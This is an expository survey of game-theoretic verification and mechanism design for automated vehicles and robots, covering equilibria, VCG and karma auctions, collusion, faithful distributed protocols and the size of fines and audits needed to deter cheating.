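Any run found this way comes from an equilibrium, because the other agents can punish a losing agent that departs from it. To answer A-Nash, EVE looks for an equilibrium that violates φ.

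In traffic, the punishment, such as blocking the road, might itself be dangerous. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) studies a stricter concept, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies must still form an equilibrium after any possible history. This excludes threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out.

### Complexity

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) compares how hard E-Nash is for different kinds of goals. GR(1) is a restricted part of LTL whose formulas have the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening".

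| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

For LTL goals, the worst-case time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, which means about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. With simpler goals, rational verification is in PSPACE, as is ordinary model checking of LTL properties, so the two are about equally hard. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but the known methods can still take exponential time.

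"Never crash" can fit the GR(1) form if the model treats a crash as permanent, because a car that is uncrashed infinitely often has then never crashed. Patient cars' goals also fit if a car that has crossed stays across.

Simpler goals don't reduce the number of states, however. If each of ten cars has 50 possible combinations of position and speed, they have about 10¹⁷ joint states. The results in the table also assume that every agent sees the whole state. Without that assumption, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) solves a related problem when the agents' information forms a hierarchy.

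### What the tools can handle

One case study for EVE had two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid with randomly placed obstacles. Each robot had to reach the other's starting corner, moving one square at every step. The property to check was that the robots never occupy the same square at the same time.

A safe equilibrium doesn't always exist. In one 4×4 layout, only one of the two robots had room to shuttle back and forth while the other passed, and there was no equilibrium in which both robots reached their goals without a crash. In another layout, both had room and a safe equilibrium existed.

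Gutierrez and colleagues timed EVE on five random layouts of each size. On a 7×7 grid with 21 obstacles, the model had 228 states on average, or 909 after EVE combined it with the goals. Answering E-Nash took an average of 49 seconds on a desktop computer. The time rose from 1.6 seconds on a 4×4 grid to 22.5 seconds on a 5×5 grid, although the model grew only from 40 to 94 states. EVE spent most of the extra time translating the safety property, which became longer because each coordinate needed three binary digits instead of two.

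Adding agents slows the check more. In a test with servers that exchange updates, EVE took 336 seconds to solve A-Nash for six servers and 64 states. With seven servers and 128 states, it hadn't finished after two hours. These timings are from 2020 on an ordinary computer, but a computer a hundred times faster would probably handle only one or two more servers, because the time grew more than tenfold with each of the last few added.

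MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, can also search for equilibria, but only among strategies that depend on the current state and not on the past. It was faster than EVE with two or three servers, took almost an hour with four, and timed out with five. In one test game, MCMAS missed an equilibrium that EVE found, because EVE's strategies can respond to the other agents' past actions.

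PRISM-games handles systems that involve chance, such as unreliable radio links, so it can calculate how likely a crash is. This suits a requirement such as "at most one crash in a million encounters". According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), it constructs the whole game, checks properties and produces strategies. Because it constructs every state, large numbers of vehicles are a problem here too.

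### Rational synthesis

A computer can also try to construct a protocol whose equilibria are safe, instead of checking an existing one. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced this problem in *Rational Synthesis* (2009). Given a goal for the system and a goal for each agent, the computer must produce a program for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. Together, the program and strategies must satisfy the system's goal, and no agent may gain by departing from its suggested strategy.

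Fisman and colleagues give the example of two computers that share files. Each wants to keep downloading and gains nothing from uploading. If one uploads first and then copies whatever the other did in the previous step, the other can keep downloading only by uploading too. The researchers compare the suggested strategies to a published industry standard. If the standard is an equilibrium, a programmer who expects everyone else to follow it has no reason to depart from it.

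But agents might settle on an equilibrium other than the one suggested. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) therefore studies a non-cooperative version, in which the system must satisfy its goal in every equilibrium the agents could reach.

Suppose the system in the hurried-cars example is a traffic light that shows green to A and red to B. "A goes and B yields" is a safe equilibrium, so the light solves the cooperative version. But the light doesn't change what the cars can do or what their drivers want, so the unsafe outcome "both go" is still an equilibrium and the light fails the non-cooperative version. A barrier that keeps B out until A has left solves both versions.

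A company that controls its own fleet but not its rivals' can also check a program it has already written for its cars. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) is about checking whether a given controller achieves its goal against every rational response by the other agents.

### Assume-admissible synthesis

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) proposes a method that doesn't require agents to settle on the same equilibrium. An agent's strategy is *dominated* if another of its strategies does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. A strategy that isn't dominated is *admissible*. For each agent, the method looks for an admissible strategy that achieves the agent's goal against every admissible strategy of the other agents.

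Their theory covers games in which agents take turns, so suppose A moves first and B sees its move. If A enters the crossing and B is patient, driving into A is dominated, because B could wait and still get across. A can therefore enter safely, assuming only that B won't act against its own goal. If B is hurried, it has already missed its goal and loses nothing more by hitting A. Driving into A is then not dominated, so A can't rely on B to wait.

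When the method finds a solution, any group of agents can switch to other admissible strategies and the remaining agents will still achieve their goals. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a Nash equilibrium, which covers only one agent switching at a time.

Brenguier and colleagues compare the methods on a program that schedules tasks for a device. In one equilibrium, the scheduler and the device follow an exact sequence of requests and replies, and if either departs from it, each sabotages the other forever. The assume-admissible scheduler serves requests in an order that meets the deadlines, and it works with any device that pursues its own goal sensibly. Deciding whether assume-admissible strategies exist is PSPACE-complete in general, but takes polynomial time when every goal is to keep returning to certain states.

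### When the goals are unknown

All these methods take the agents' goals as input, and a small change in a goal can reverse the answer, as it does at the crossing. An engineer who is unsure of the goals can repeat the check for every plausible combination. At the crossing, A-Nash fails only if both cars are hurried. If just one is, the patient car gains by yielding, so the crash is no longer an equilibrium. But ten cars with two possible goals each would require 1,024 checks.

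A worst-case check needs no information about the other agents' goals. In *alternating-time temporal logic*, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that A has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the others do. At the crossing, A can wait forever to guarantee that it never crashes, but it can't guarantee that it also gets across. In Brice's extreme example, a self-driving car must protect its passenger even if all other drivers conspire to kill them, so its best strategy is to stay locked in a garage.

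*ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool for verifying what agents can guarantee in the worst case, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds average payoffs to the logic.

### Groups that depart together

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) accounts for groups by replacing Nash equilibrium with the *core*, the set of joint strategies that no group of agents can gain by abandoning together. The core excludes the crash between Liniger and Lygeros's two race cars, because both would gain by changing paths together. It doesn't exclude the crash between the two hurried cars, because they can't both be across after one step.

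In the basic version of the core, a group counts as gaining only if it gains no matter what the other agents do. Suppose two cars from one fleet want to push in ahead of a queue of patient drivers. The drivers could refuse to brake and crash into the fleet's cars, so the fleet has no guaranteed gain and the basic version treats the queue as stable. A second version ignores responses that leave the other agents worse off than before, such as crashing. The fleet then gains by pushing in, because the drivers would brake and still get across eventually. The complexity of problems involving the core ranges from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in triply exponential time.

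Brice instead uses *strong secure equilibria*, in which no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. This concept can represent all three kinds of agent. Brice models a malicious agent as one that always achieves its goal, so nothing can deter it from joining an attack. An obedient agent is modeled as being harmed whenever anyone else is, so it never joins one. Deciding whether a suitable strong secure equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for a standard class of games.

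### What the model leaves out

A check that every equilibrium is safe can also pass because there are no equilibria. Suppose car A wants to be in the same lane as car B to block it, B wants to be in a different lane, and each chooses once. Whatever they choose, one of them would gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium unless they choose at random. If random choices are excluded, "every equilibrium is safe" is true, but so is "every equilibrium ends in a crash". EVE can separately check whether an equilibrium exists. Brice calls a related problem the "temptation of chaos" and proposes testing a system against responses that are as close to rational as possible.

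Real vehicles move continuously, but in these models they move in steps. The safety property rules out only two robots being on the same square at the same time. If two robots on neighbouring squares swapped places, they would pass through each other without violating it. This can't happen in the case study, because the robots start an even number of squares apart and both move at every step. A model that let them stand still would need an extra rule against swapping. Smaller squares and shorter steps would bring the model closer to real motion but also add states.

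Another option is to check the agents while they run. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) does this for negotiating agents built on large language models, testing each message against fixed rules instead of proving properties of every possible state. Its authors knew of no earlier work that used formal multi-agent verification to check whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol. Checking messages is practical in a live system, and a program can block an invalid offer before anyone acts on it, but it is harder to stop a car that has already entered the crossing out of turn.

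## Can the rules make truthful reports the best choice?

Rational verification means working out how agents will behave, given their goals and the rules. A mechanism designer instead looks for rules under which self-interested agents gain nothing by lying.

### Two cars at a first-come, first-served junction

Sayin and colleagues study the smallest case, with two cars. Each car reports when it would like to cross, and a manager lets the car with the earlier reported time cross at exactly that time. The other car crosses at its own reported time or, if the junction is still occupied then, as soon as it is clear. A car is worse off the further its assigned time is from its desired time, whether earlier or later.

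Suppose car A wants to cross at 10 seconds and car B at 12, crossing takes 4 seconds, and each car's loss is the square of the gap between its preferred and assigned times. With honest reports, A crosses at 10 and B at 14, so the losses are 0 and 4. Crossing at 9 and 13 would give each car a loss of 1, which halves the total. Honest reports can't produce that schedule, because the manager never assigns a car a time earlier than the one it reported.

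B gains nothing by crossing before A. If it reports 9.9, it crosses 2.1 seconds too early, at a cost of 4.41. B can gain, however, by making A cross earlier. If B reports a time just after 9, A does best to report 9 and stay in front. A then crosses at 9 and B at 13, and B's cost falls from 4 to 1. Neither car can now gain by changing its report alone, so these false reports form a Nash equilibrium.

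This equilibrium is one of many. If both cars can arrive by 8 seconds, A can report anything from 8 to just under 10 in equilibrium, and the cars may not settle on the same equilibrium.

When the desired times are closer together, jumping ahead does reduce B's cost. If B wants to cross at 11 and reports that truthfully, it waits until 14, at a cost of 9. If it reports 9.9 instead, it goes first at a cost of 1.21, while A's cost rises from 0 to 15.21.

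In some equilibria, B reports a time at which it couldn't physically arrive, because it expects A to report an earlier one. Sayin and colleagues assume a regulation that makes each car cross at exactly its assigned time. If A didn't report an earlier time, B would get a crossing time it couldn't meet, and its late crossing might overlap with A's.

Their remedy is a program that plays the game for the cars. Each car sends the program its earliest possible crossing time and its desired time, and the program submits the reports that form the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. For desired times of 10 and 12, the cars cross at 9 and 13, and there are no payments. Sayin and colleagues call this mechanism strategyproof, citing the revelation principle, a theorem that converts an equilibrium of one mechanism into truthful reporting in another.

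The example contradicts them. If B claims to want 11 instead of 12, the program assigns 8.5 and 12.5, each 1.5 seconds from the car's reported wish. B is then only half a second from its true wish, so its cost falls from 1 to 0.25, while A's rises from 1 to 2.25. The revelation principle applies only when each agent's strategy depends solely on what it knows about itself. In these equilibria, a car's best report also depends on the other car's wishes, which is probably why the argument fails.

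The lie doesn't endanger anyone, because the program still keeps the crossings 4 seconds apart. The analysis covers only two cars, and Sayin and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

### Charging for the loss an agent causes

Payments can remove the gain from lying about preferences, for any number of agents. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends Vickrey's second-price rule, under which the winner pays the second-highest bid, to any choice between outcomes:

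1. Each agent reports what every outcome is worth to it.
2. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others.

In symbols, agent i pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − Σ v̂ⱼ(x)

where x is the chosen outcome, v̂ⱼ(x) is what agent j says x is worth, and the sum covers everyone except i. W₋ᵢ is the highest total that the others could have reached if i had been absent.

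Suppose cars A, B and C want the same slot at a junction, and the slot is worth 3 euros to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. A gets the slot and pays 2 euros, the value B would have got from it if A weren't there. B and C pay nothing, because their presence doesn't affect anyone else. If there were two slots, A and B would get them, and each would pay 1 euro for keeping C out.

The proof that lying doesn't help takes a few lines. Agent i ends up with its true value for the outcome minus its payment:

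vᵢ(x) + Σ v̂ⱼ(x) − W₋ᵢ

Agent i can't influence W₋ᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the mechanism to choose the x that maximises the first two terms. The mechanism chooses the x that maximises v̂ᵢ(x) + Σ v̂ⱼ(x), which equals the sum of those two terms if i reports its true values. Whether or not the other agents are honest, a lie can't lead to a better outcome for i, and it often leads to a worse one.

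VCG payments don't generally sum to zero, so somebody has to keep the money or return it without changing the incentives. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2020), in *Social Resource Allocation in a Mobility System with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, design tolls and subsidies for automated cars that do sum to zero. Each traveller pays a price that the other travellers propose. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because it holds at a Nash equilibrium and no longer makes honesty the best choice whatever the others report.

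### Auctions at every crossing

*SPARCAS* (Das, Nath and Saha, 2019) applies VCG to robots that have different owners and share a network of tracks. The tracks meet at small roundabouts, each divided into slots. At every time step, the robots in or near a roundabout announce their current slot, the slot they want next and the value of moving now. They then all calculate the same permitted set of moves, the one with the highest total value, and the same VCG payments.

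A simpler version, which held a second-price auction between each pair of conflicting robots, prevented collisions but not deadlock. Four robots could fill a four-slot roundabout, each waiting for the next one's slot. SPARCAS therefore keeps at least one slot empty.

Das and colleagues simulated up to 500 robots. M*, a planner that finds the best joint plan, couldn't handle more than 75 robots within its 20-minute limit. When both finished, the SPARCAS routes were almost as short as those from M*. On a 100-by-100 grid, 95% of the robots paid nothing. With 75 robots, the average payment was about 0.5% of the average value.

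The proof treats each step as a separate auction and assumes that robots care only about the next move. Suppose moving now is worth 1 to a robot, but a delay would make it reach the next roundabout at a busy time and lose another 2 there. It would then gain by bidding 3 instead of 1. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to a later scheme that also auctions one move at a time.

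### Planning whole routes

Friedrich and colleagues instead plan every robot's whole route at once. Each robot reports the value of reaching its goal and the cost of each time step. If reaching its goal is worth 10 to a robot and each step costs it 1, a six-step route leaves it with 4.

The first mechanism combines VCG payments with an exact planner. To calculate the payments, it must solve the planning problem once with all the robots and once more for each robot, leaving that robot out, so 100 robots require 101 solutions. Even one solution may take too long, because the planner's worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of robots.

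Using a faster, approximate planner instead can give robots a reason to misreport. Suppose A's route blocks those of B and C, which don't block each other. Going now is worth 3 to A and 2 each to B and C. The best plan lets B and C go, for a total of 4, but a quick planner might start with the highest reported value and send A. Under the VCG formula, A then pays 4, the loss to B and C, for a turn worth 3. A would be better off claiming that its turn is worth only 1. B would gain by claiming 4, since it would then go and pay 1 for a turn worth 2.

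A robot gains from either lie because the planner no longer chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, as the proof requires. The planner can fix this by listing possible plans before it looks at the reported values and costs, then finding the plan on that list with the highest reported total, without approximating. Such a planner is called *maximal in range*. The proof then works as before, because no robot can change the list and an honest report makes the planner pick the plan on it that is best for that robot after payment.

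Friedrich and colleagues' fastest mechanism, Monte-Carlo prioritized planning, builds its list of plans from random priority orders. For each order, it plans the robots' routes one after another, and each route must avoid those already planned. The tests mostly used 100 orders, but even ten robots can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so the mechanism may miss the best plan. This gives nobody a reason to lie. The mechanism calculates payments from the same list, so it doesn't have to plan again with each robot left out in turn.

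They tested it on four standard maps, with up to 1,000 robots on one and 3,000 on another. Each run had a limit of 60 or 90 minutes. The random-order mechanism scaled to large groups, but the exact mechanism and another that searched priority orders exhaustively did not. In a test with 1,810 robots, almost all payments were zero or very small.

The baseline in these tests was a single random priority order with no payments. It is also strategyproof because it ignores what robots report about their values, so truthfulness alone doesn't require payments. The payments let a planner use the reports to give turns to the robots that need them most, and the random-order mechanism did achieve higher total welfare than the baseline. The European Union's rules for drone airspace use first come, first served, according to Friedrich and colleagues.

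A plan with the highest total can still leave some robots far worse off than others. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026) discard unfair plans before choosing the best of the rest. In one version, a plan is fair if no two robots' results differ by more than a set amount, ε. On maps from 16 by 16 to 81 by 65 squares, the faster of their two planners finished in about 3 seconds or less, but the planners solved a smaller share of runs as the number of robots grew.

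They state that their mechanism is truthful but give no proof. One reason to doubt this is that the fairness test uses reported costs, so a robot can affect which plans are on the list. Suppose arriving is worth 10 to each of two robots, X and Y, each step costs each of them 1, and ε is 1. Plan P gives X four steps and Y three, leaving them with 6 and 7, so it is fair. Plan Q gives X three steps and Y five, leaving them with 7 and 5, so it is not fair. If X claims that a step costs it 2, P appears to leave X with 2 and Y with 7, while Q appears to leave them with 4 and 5. Q then replaces P on the list, and X gets the shorter route. Payments might cancel X's gain, but a proof would have to show that they do.

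### What truthfulness adds to safety

These planners guarantee collision-free plans even if robots misreport their preferences. In every plan on Friedrich and colleagues' list, no two robots occupy the same place at the same time or swap places along the same edge. A robot that falsely claims a delay would cost it a million euros may get a different plan, but that plan is also collision-free.

A mechanism that gives the turn to the agent that values it most may also improve safety indirectly, because the agents that must wait are those that lose least by waiting, so they have less reason to drive on regardless. If A would lose 3 euros by waiting and B only 1, sending A first means that the waiting agent would gain 1 euro by jumping the queue instead of 3.

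False reports about physical facts can cause collisions, because the planner uses those facts to decide which plans are collision-free. Friedrich and colleagues assume that robots report their true start and goal, since a route between the wrong places would be useless to them. That is reasonable for a destination but less convincing for speed or braking ability, which a robot might overstate to get a tighter slot. If a loaded robot claimed to cover one square per step but needed two steps, it would still be on a square when the next robot arrived. The SPARCAS proof assumes that robots lie only about the value of moving, so it doesn't cover a robot that announces the wrong slot, which could cause another robot to drive into it.

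Both papers also assume that the robots carry out the plan, which no payment for truthful reports can ensure.

### Rich and poor drivers

In an auction, a driver's bid depends on wealth as well as urgency. A rich driver may pay 5 euros to save a minute on the way to a golf course, while a poor driver who is about to lose a job can offer only 1 euro. VCG makes truthful bidding the best choice for both, but the rich driver still goes first.

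*Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes a simulated junction where drivers bid for space, and reports that delay fell noticeably as bids rose from 100 to 150 cents and levelled off above about 1,000 cents. Even unlimited money couldn't eliminate delay, because a rich driver still gets stuck behind poorer ones in the same lane. A single high bid can also hold up several other cars that could have crossed together. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) calls this the "social cost" of favouring drivers who value time highly, and notes that it grows with traffic.

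According to *CARMA* (2022), charging drivers in credits instead of euros still favours those with high incomes if the credits can be traded. But without money, it is generally hard to make truthful reports the best choice, because the designer loses the most flexible way to reward and penalize them.

### Karma credits

Karma is a credit that an agent earns by giving way and can't buy or sell. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each car has a balance between 0 and 12. When two cars meet at a junction, each bids some of its karma. The higher bidder goes first and gives the other car the karma it bid, or as much of it as the other car can take without exceeding 12.

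A karma bid can't exceed the car's balance, and a winning bid uses some of it up, whereas a car in *Rules of the Road* could claim 1,000 tokens in every conflict without giving anything up. The karma scheme therefore needs a record of balances that cars can't falsify, for which Censi and colleagues suggest a blockchain.

Karma isn't strategyproof. A car that isn't in a hurry should bid nothing, but the best bid for an urgent car depends on its balance, what others bid and how much it cares about future trips. Censi and colleagues therefore calculated Nash equilibria and simulated 200 cars. Half the time a car was in a hurry and lost 3 by waiting, and the rest of the time it lost nothing by waiting.

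With random turns, an encounter causes an average loss of 1.5. A controller that knew who was in a hurry could halve this to 0.75, because an urgent car would have to wait only when it met another urgent car. Self-interested cars that gave enough weight to the future nearly matched this controller in efficiency and fairness. Cars that cared only about the present bid all their karma whenever they were in a hurry, which was much less efficient but still better than random turns. A taxi company about to retire a car would have little reason to save that car's karma.

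People also seem able to use karma without much practice. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 400 online participants in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, participants met in random pairs and bid for a resource that was worth more to them in some rounds than in others. The winners' payments went back to the whole group in equal shares.

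Ninety percent of participants were better off than under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding. The most common mistake was bidding too much when the resource was worth little. Participants started with 9 credits and still benefited when their bids differed from the equilibrium by an average of 3 to 4 credits. The experiment tested only the division of a resource, so nobody could gain by driving on after losing a bid. Food banks in the United States use a similar system to bid for donated food.

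Other designs extend karma beyond pairs of cars. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a motorway with priority lanes, where the highest bidders get in until the lanes are full. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026) uses karma to decide which of two warehouse robots must change its route. This method made service times more equal without reducing overall efficiency. But the robots cooperate, so the results don't show whether self-interested owners could exploit the scheme.

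### Collusion and false names

The VCG proof covers only one agent lying alone, which is the k = 1 case of (k, t)-robustness. Two agents can often gain by lying together.

Collusion sometimes affects only the payments. In the auction for one slot, suppose the same company owns A and B, which value the slot at 3 and 2 euros. If B bids nothing, A still wins but pays 1 euro instead of 2. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that in a VCG auction of several items, colluders bid either their true value or zero, and don't win more items than they would by bidding honestly. Collusion does serious damage in such an auction only when the coalition is large.

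With routes, two colluders can be enough to change who goes. Take the robots from the approximate planner example, where A blocks B and C and going now is worth 3 to A, but suppose it is worth only 1 each to B and C. If all three report honestly, VCG sends A. If B and C both claim 4, they go instead, and neither pays anything. Without B, C's claimed 4 would still have beaten A's 3, so B seems to cause no loss, and the same is true of C. If only B lied, it would pay 2 for a turn worth 1.

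*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) describes similar weaknesses in electricity auctions, where a central operator buys power from competing suppliers. It focuses on preventing collusion among bidders who would lose if they bid honestly, as B and C would here.

One owner can produce a similar effect by using several names. Suppose B and C belong to one company and their turns are worth 2 each. As a single bidder, the company pays 3, which is A's entire loss. If it registers them as separate bidders, each pays only 1, because the other's bid of 2 covers the rest of A's loss. The company then pays 2 in total instead of 3, without misstating any value.

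*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names can't help a bidder when the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns, meaning an extra item is worth less to them the more they already have. A's valuation breaks this condition because the space used by B and the space used by C are each worthless to A without the other.

Auctions in which bidders can't gain by using false names can be very inefficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no such auction with m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare. For nine items, that limit is 20%.

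Karma can be manipulated too. A driver who could open a new account whenever the old one ran out would always have karma to spend. And under Censi and colleagues' rule, a car can pass karma to an accomplice by bidding high against the accomplice, even though karma is supposed to be non-transferable. Sharing each payment among everyone, as in Elokda and colleagues' experiment, largely prevents such transfers.

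False names are harder to create on the road than online, because an authority can tie each radio identity to a registered vehicle. But a fleet owner with hundreds of registered vehicles can use their real identities instead.

### Fleets as single players

A fleet can exploit rules that work well for separate owners. SPARCAS, for example, shares the money from each roundabout among robots that are elsewhere. Suppose one company owns half of those robots, and its robot at the roundabout values a move at 1, and a rival bids 1.5. If the company's robot bids 1, it loses, the rival pays 1, and the company's other robots receive 0.5. If it bids 1.4, it still loses, but the rival pays 1.4 and the company's other robots receive 0.7. The company gains by exaggerating, although a robot with a separate owner would not.

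Fleets can also gain by choosing routes together. In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) simulated ten automated and five human-driven cars with a choice of two routes. At first all of them took the shorter route, and no car could save time by switching alone. The routes met at a traffic light that adapted to demand. If at least two cars took the longer route, its green phase grew from 19 to 31 seconds and the shorter route's shrank from 21 to 9.

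Three automated cars could therefore save time by switching together. Psarou and colleagues call such a group a club.

| Automated car | Travel time before | Travel time after |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 (member) | 58 s | 52 s |
| Car 5 (member) | 59 s | 52 s |
| Car 6 (member) | 59 s | 57 s |
| Car 0 (not a member) | 27 s | 77 s |
| Average of all ten | 48.3 s | 56.6 s |

Psarou and colleagues put the increase across all vehicles, including human-driven ones, at about 30%. Other cars' reactions help only temporarily. Car 0 can cut its time to 53 seconds by following the club, which lowers the automated cars' average to 54.4 seconds. But a human-driven car then gains by switching too, which raises the automated cars' average to 59.9 seconds. At that point, none of the automated cars can save time by switching alone.

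Clubs were possible under 244 combinations of light settings and traffic mix. They can't form in this network if the light's timing is fixed, because the last member to set out would travel the longer route at least as fast alone as with the club. If it gained by switching with the club, it would also gain by switching alone.

The study is a demonstration on one small network, and Psarou and colleagues don't know how often clubs would form in real traffic. They suggest that a fleet operator could find clubs by simulating the next day's commute overnight. The only harm is delay, as it is when a car exaggerates its urgency.

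If everyone valued time equally, a VCG charge on the whole fleet would remove the incentive, because the three members together saved 15 seconds while car 0 alone lost 50. But whoever set the charge would have to know which cars were acting together, and cars from different companies could form a club without telling anyone.

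## What makes agents carry out what they have agreed?

VCG payments make honest bidding each agent's best choice, as long as a neutral computer collects the bids and works out the result. Without one, the agents have to do that work themselves, which gives them new ways to cheat.

In the earlier auction for one slot, cars A, B and C bid 3, 2 and 1 euros, and A won and paid 2. Suppose B's radio can't reach C, so A passes B's bid on, and C works out what A owes. A can bid its true value of 3 euros but tell C that B bid 1, and A then pays 1 euro instead of 2. If A worked out its own payment, it could announce that it owed nothing.

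### Faithful implementation

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, studied how to prevent this kind of cheating. They call a system *faithful* if self-interested agents do best by following the whole suggested program, including the parts that relay and calculate. Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004), in *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms*, give an informal test. The designer of a faithful system could give users the source code, invite them to change it, and prove that no change would benefit them. They found that BitTorrent fails this test because it has several weaknesses, even though its designer built in a reward for uploading.

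Shneidman (2008), in *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems*, divides what an agent does on a network into three kinds of action:

- Revealing information, such as a bid. It depends on private facts, so nobody else can check it directly.
- Passing messages, which means relaying what the agent received without changing it.
- Computing, which uses only information that others can also have, so they can repeat the calculation.

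Payments can make agents reveal information truthfully. For relaying and computing, having several agents do the same work and comparing the results is often easier. Without this check, agents can submit false results. In the SETI@home project, which uses volunteers' computers to search for extraterrestrial life, some users altered early versions of the program to send in junk labelled as finished work, which moved them up a leader board.

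A system is faithful if there is an equilibrium in which no agent gains by departing from the protocol in any of the three kinds of action, or in several at once. The definition covers combinations because a false bid that gains nothing alone might benefit the agent if it also alters the calculation. Shneidman shows that, to prove a system faithful, it is enough to prove that a central version of the mechanism would be strategyproof and that no agent can gain by cheating in relaying or computing, whatever else it does.

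His main example is internet routing, where networks calculate the cheapest routes together and pay one another to carry traffic. Each network's neighbours repeat its calculations, using copies of the messages it received. The network forwards those copies, but if it alters one, the neighbour that sent the original message still has the correct version. The neighbours' results then differ, and a trusted referee makes everyone repeat that phase. Networks earn nothing until the phase is complete, so cheating only delays their income. In the same way, if B and C both calculated A's payment, B's answer would be 2 euros and C's would be 1, which would expose A's lie.

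In simulations, networks handled 2 to 100 times as many messages with this checking, and 2 to 10 times as many when the best-connected networks limited their number of neighbours. The proof also assumes that agents don't collude and that the network never changes, so it doesn't apply well to a junction where the cars change every few seconds.

The cars also drive, which is not one of Shneidman's three kinds of action. Other cars can see whether car A waits its turn, much as they can check a calculation, but no referee can order the cars to repeat a crossing that ended in a crash.

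### Fines and spot checks

If an agent gains g by departing from the protocol, inspectors catch it with probability p, and it then pays a fine F, departing doesn't pay when

pF > g

If inspectors check once in 1,000 times, the fine must therefore exceed 200 euros to outweigh a gain of 0.20 euros. Gains of this size are plausible on the road. In *A Framework for Self-Enforced Optimal Interaction Between Connected Vehicles*, Stryszowski, Longo and colleagues (2020) calculated how much two vehicles save together by agreeing on a speed for 5 km instead of one following the other. The saving was 3 cents for a car behind a truck, 9 cents for two cars, and 93 cents for a hurried truck behind a car.

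*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on agents that must justify their proposals, considers a cheat who pays a fine and also loses the gain when caught. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the reports, it gives the condition for deterring cheating as p(F + g) ≥ g, where p is the chance of a check, F the fine and g the gain. For a gain of 0.20 euros, taking the gain back lowers the required fine from 200 to 199.80 euros if the chance of a check is 1 in 1,000, and from 0.40 to 0.20 euros if it is 1 in 2.

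The economist Gary Becker argued in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* that an authority might choose rare checks and enormous fines, because checks are expensive and raising fines is cheap. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) also uses a model in which only the product of detection and penalty affects what agents do, although two mixes with the same product can differ in how good they are for society.

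Raising fines has practical limits. At one check in a million, the fine would have to exceed 200,000 euros, which many car owners couldn't pay. Some drivers also gain more from cheating than others. A driver about to miss a flight might gain 5 euros by pushing in, while a fine of 200 euros with one check in 1,000 costs that driver only 0.20 euros on average. Mistaken fines weaken deterrence further, because honest drivers pay them too. If inspectors catch a cheat once in 1,000 times but also fine an honest driver once in 5,000, cheating raises the chance of a fine by only 0.0008, and the fine must rise to 250 euros.

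Inspectors can deter cheating with smaller fines if they choose whom to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lets the chance of an audit depend on what the agent reports. Suppose a junction can check one car in 1,000, and only one in 50 claims to have stopped, which wins it priority. If the junction checks only those cars, it can check one in 20 of them, and any fine above 4 euros deters a false claim worth 0.20 euros. The paper's real example is China's export control authority, which fines companies five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the whole turnover were profit, a tenfold fine would deter only exporters who thought their chance of being caught was above 10%.

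The inspector may have incentives too. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2018) models a motorway where low-priority vehicles can falsify their radio messages to enter a priority lane. The operator pays for each inspection and keeps the fines. If an inspection costs 5 euros and the fine is 200, inspections cover their cost only when at least 2.5% of the cars in the lane are cheating. When fewer cheat, the operator stops checking, and cheating becomes attractive again. Raising the fine to 1,000 euros lowers the break-even share to 0.5%, but no fine reduces it to zero.

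In Wu and colleagues' model, cheating disappears if falsifying a message costs more than the faster lane saves. The authority could also deter cheating by committing to a fixed inspection rate, even when inspections find nobody to fine. The operator in the model has no reason to do this, because it counts only fines and inspection costs, not the delay that cheats cause.

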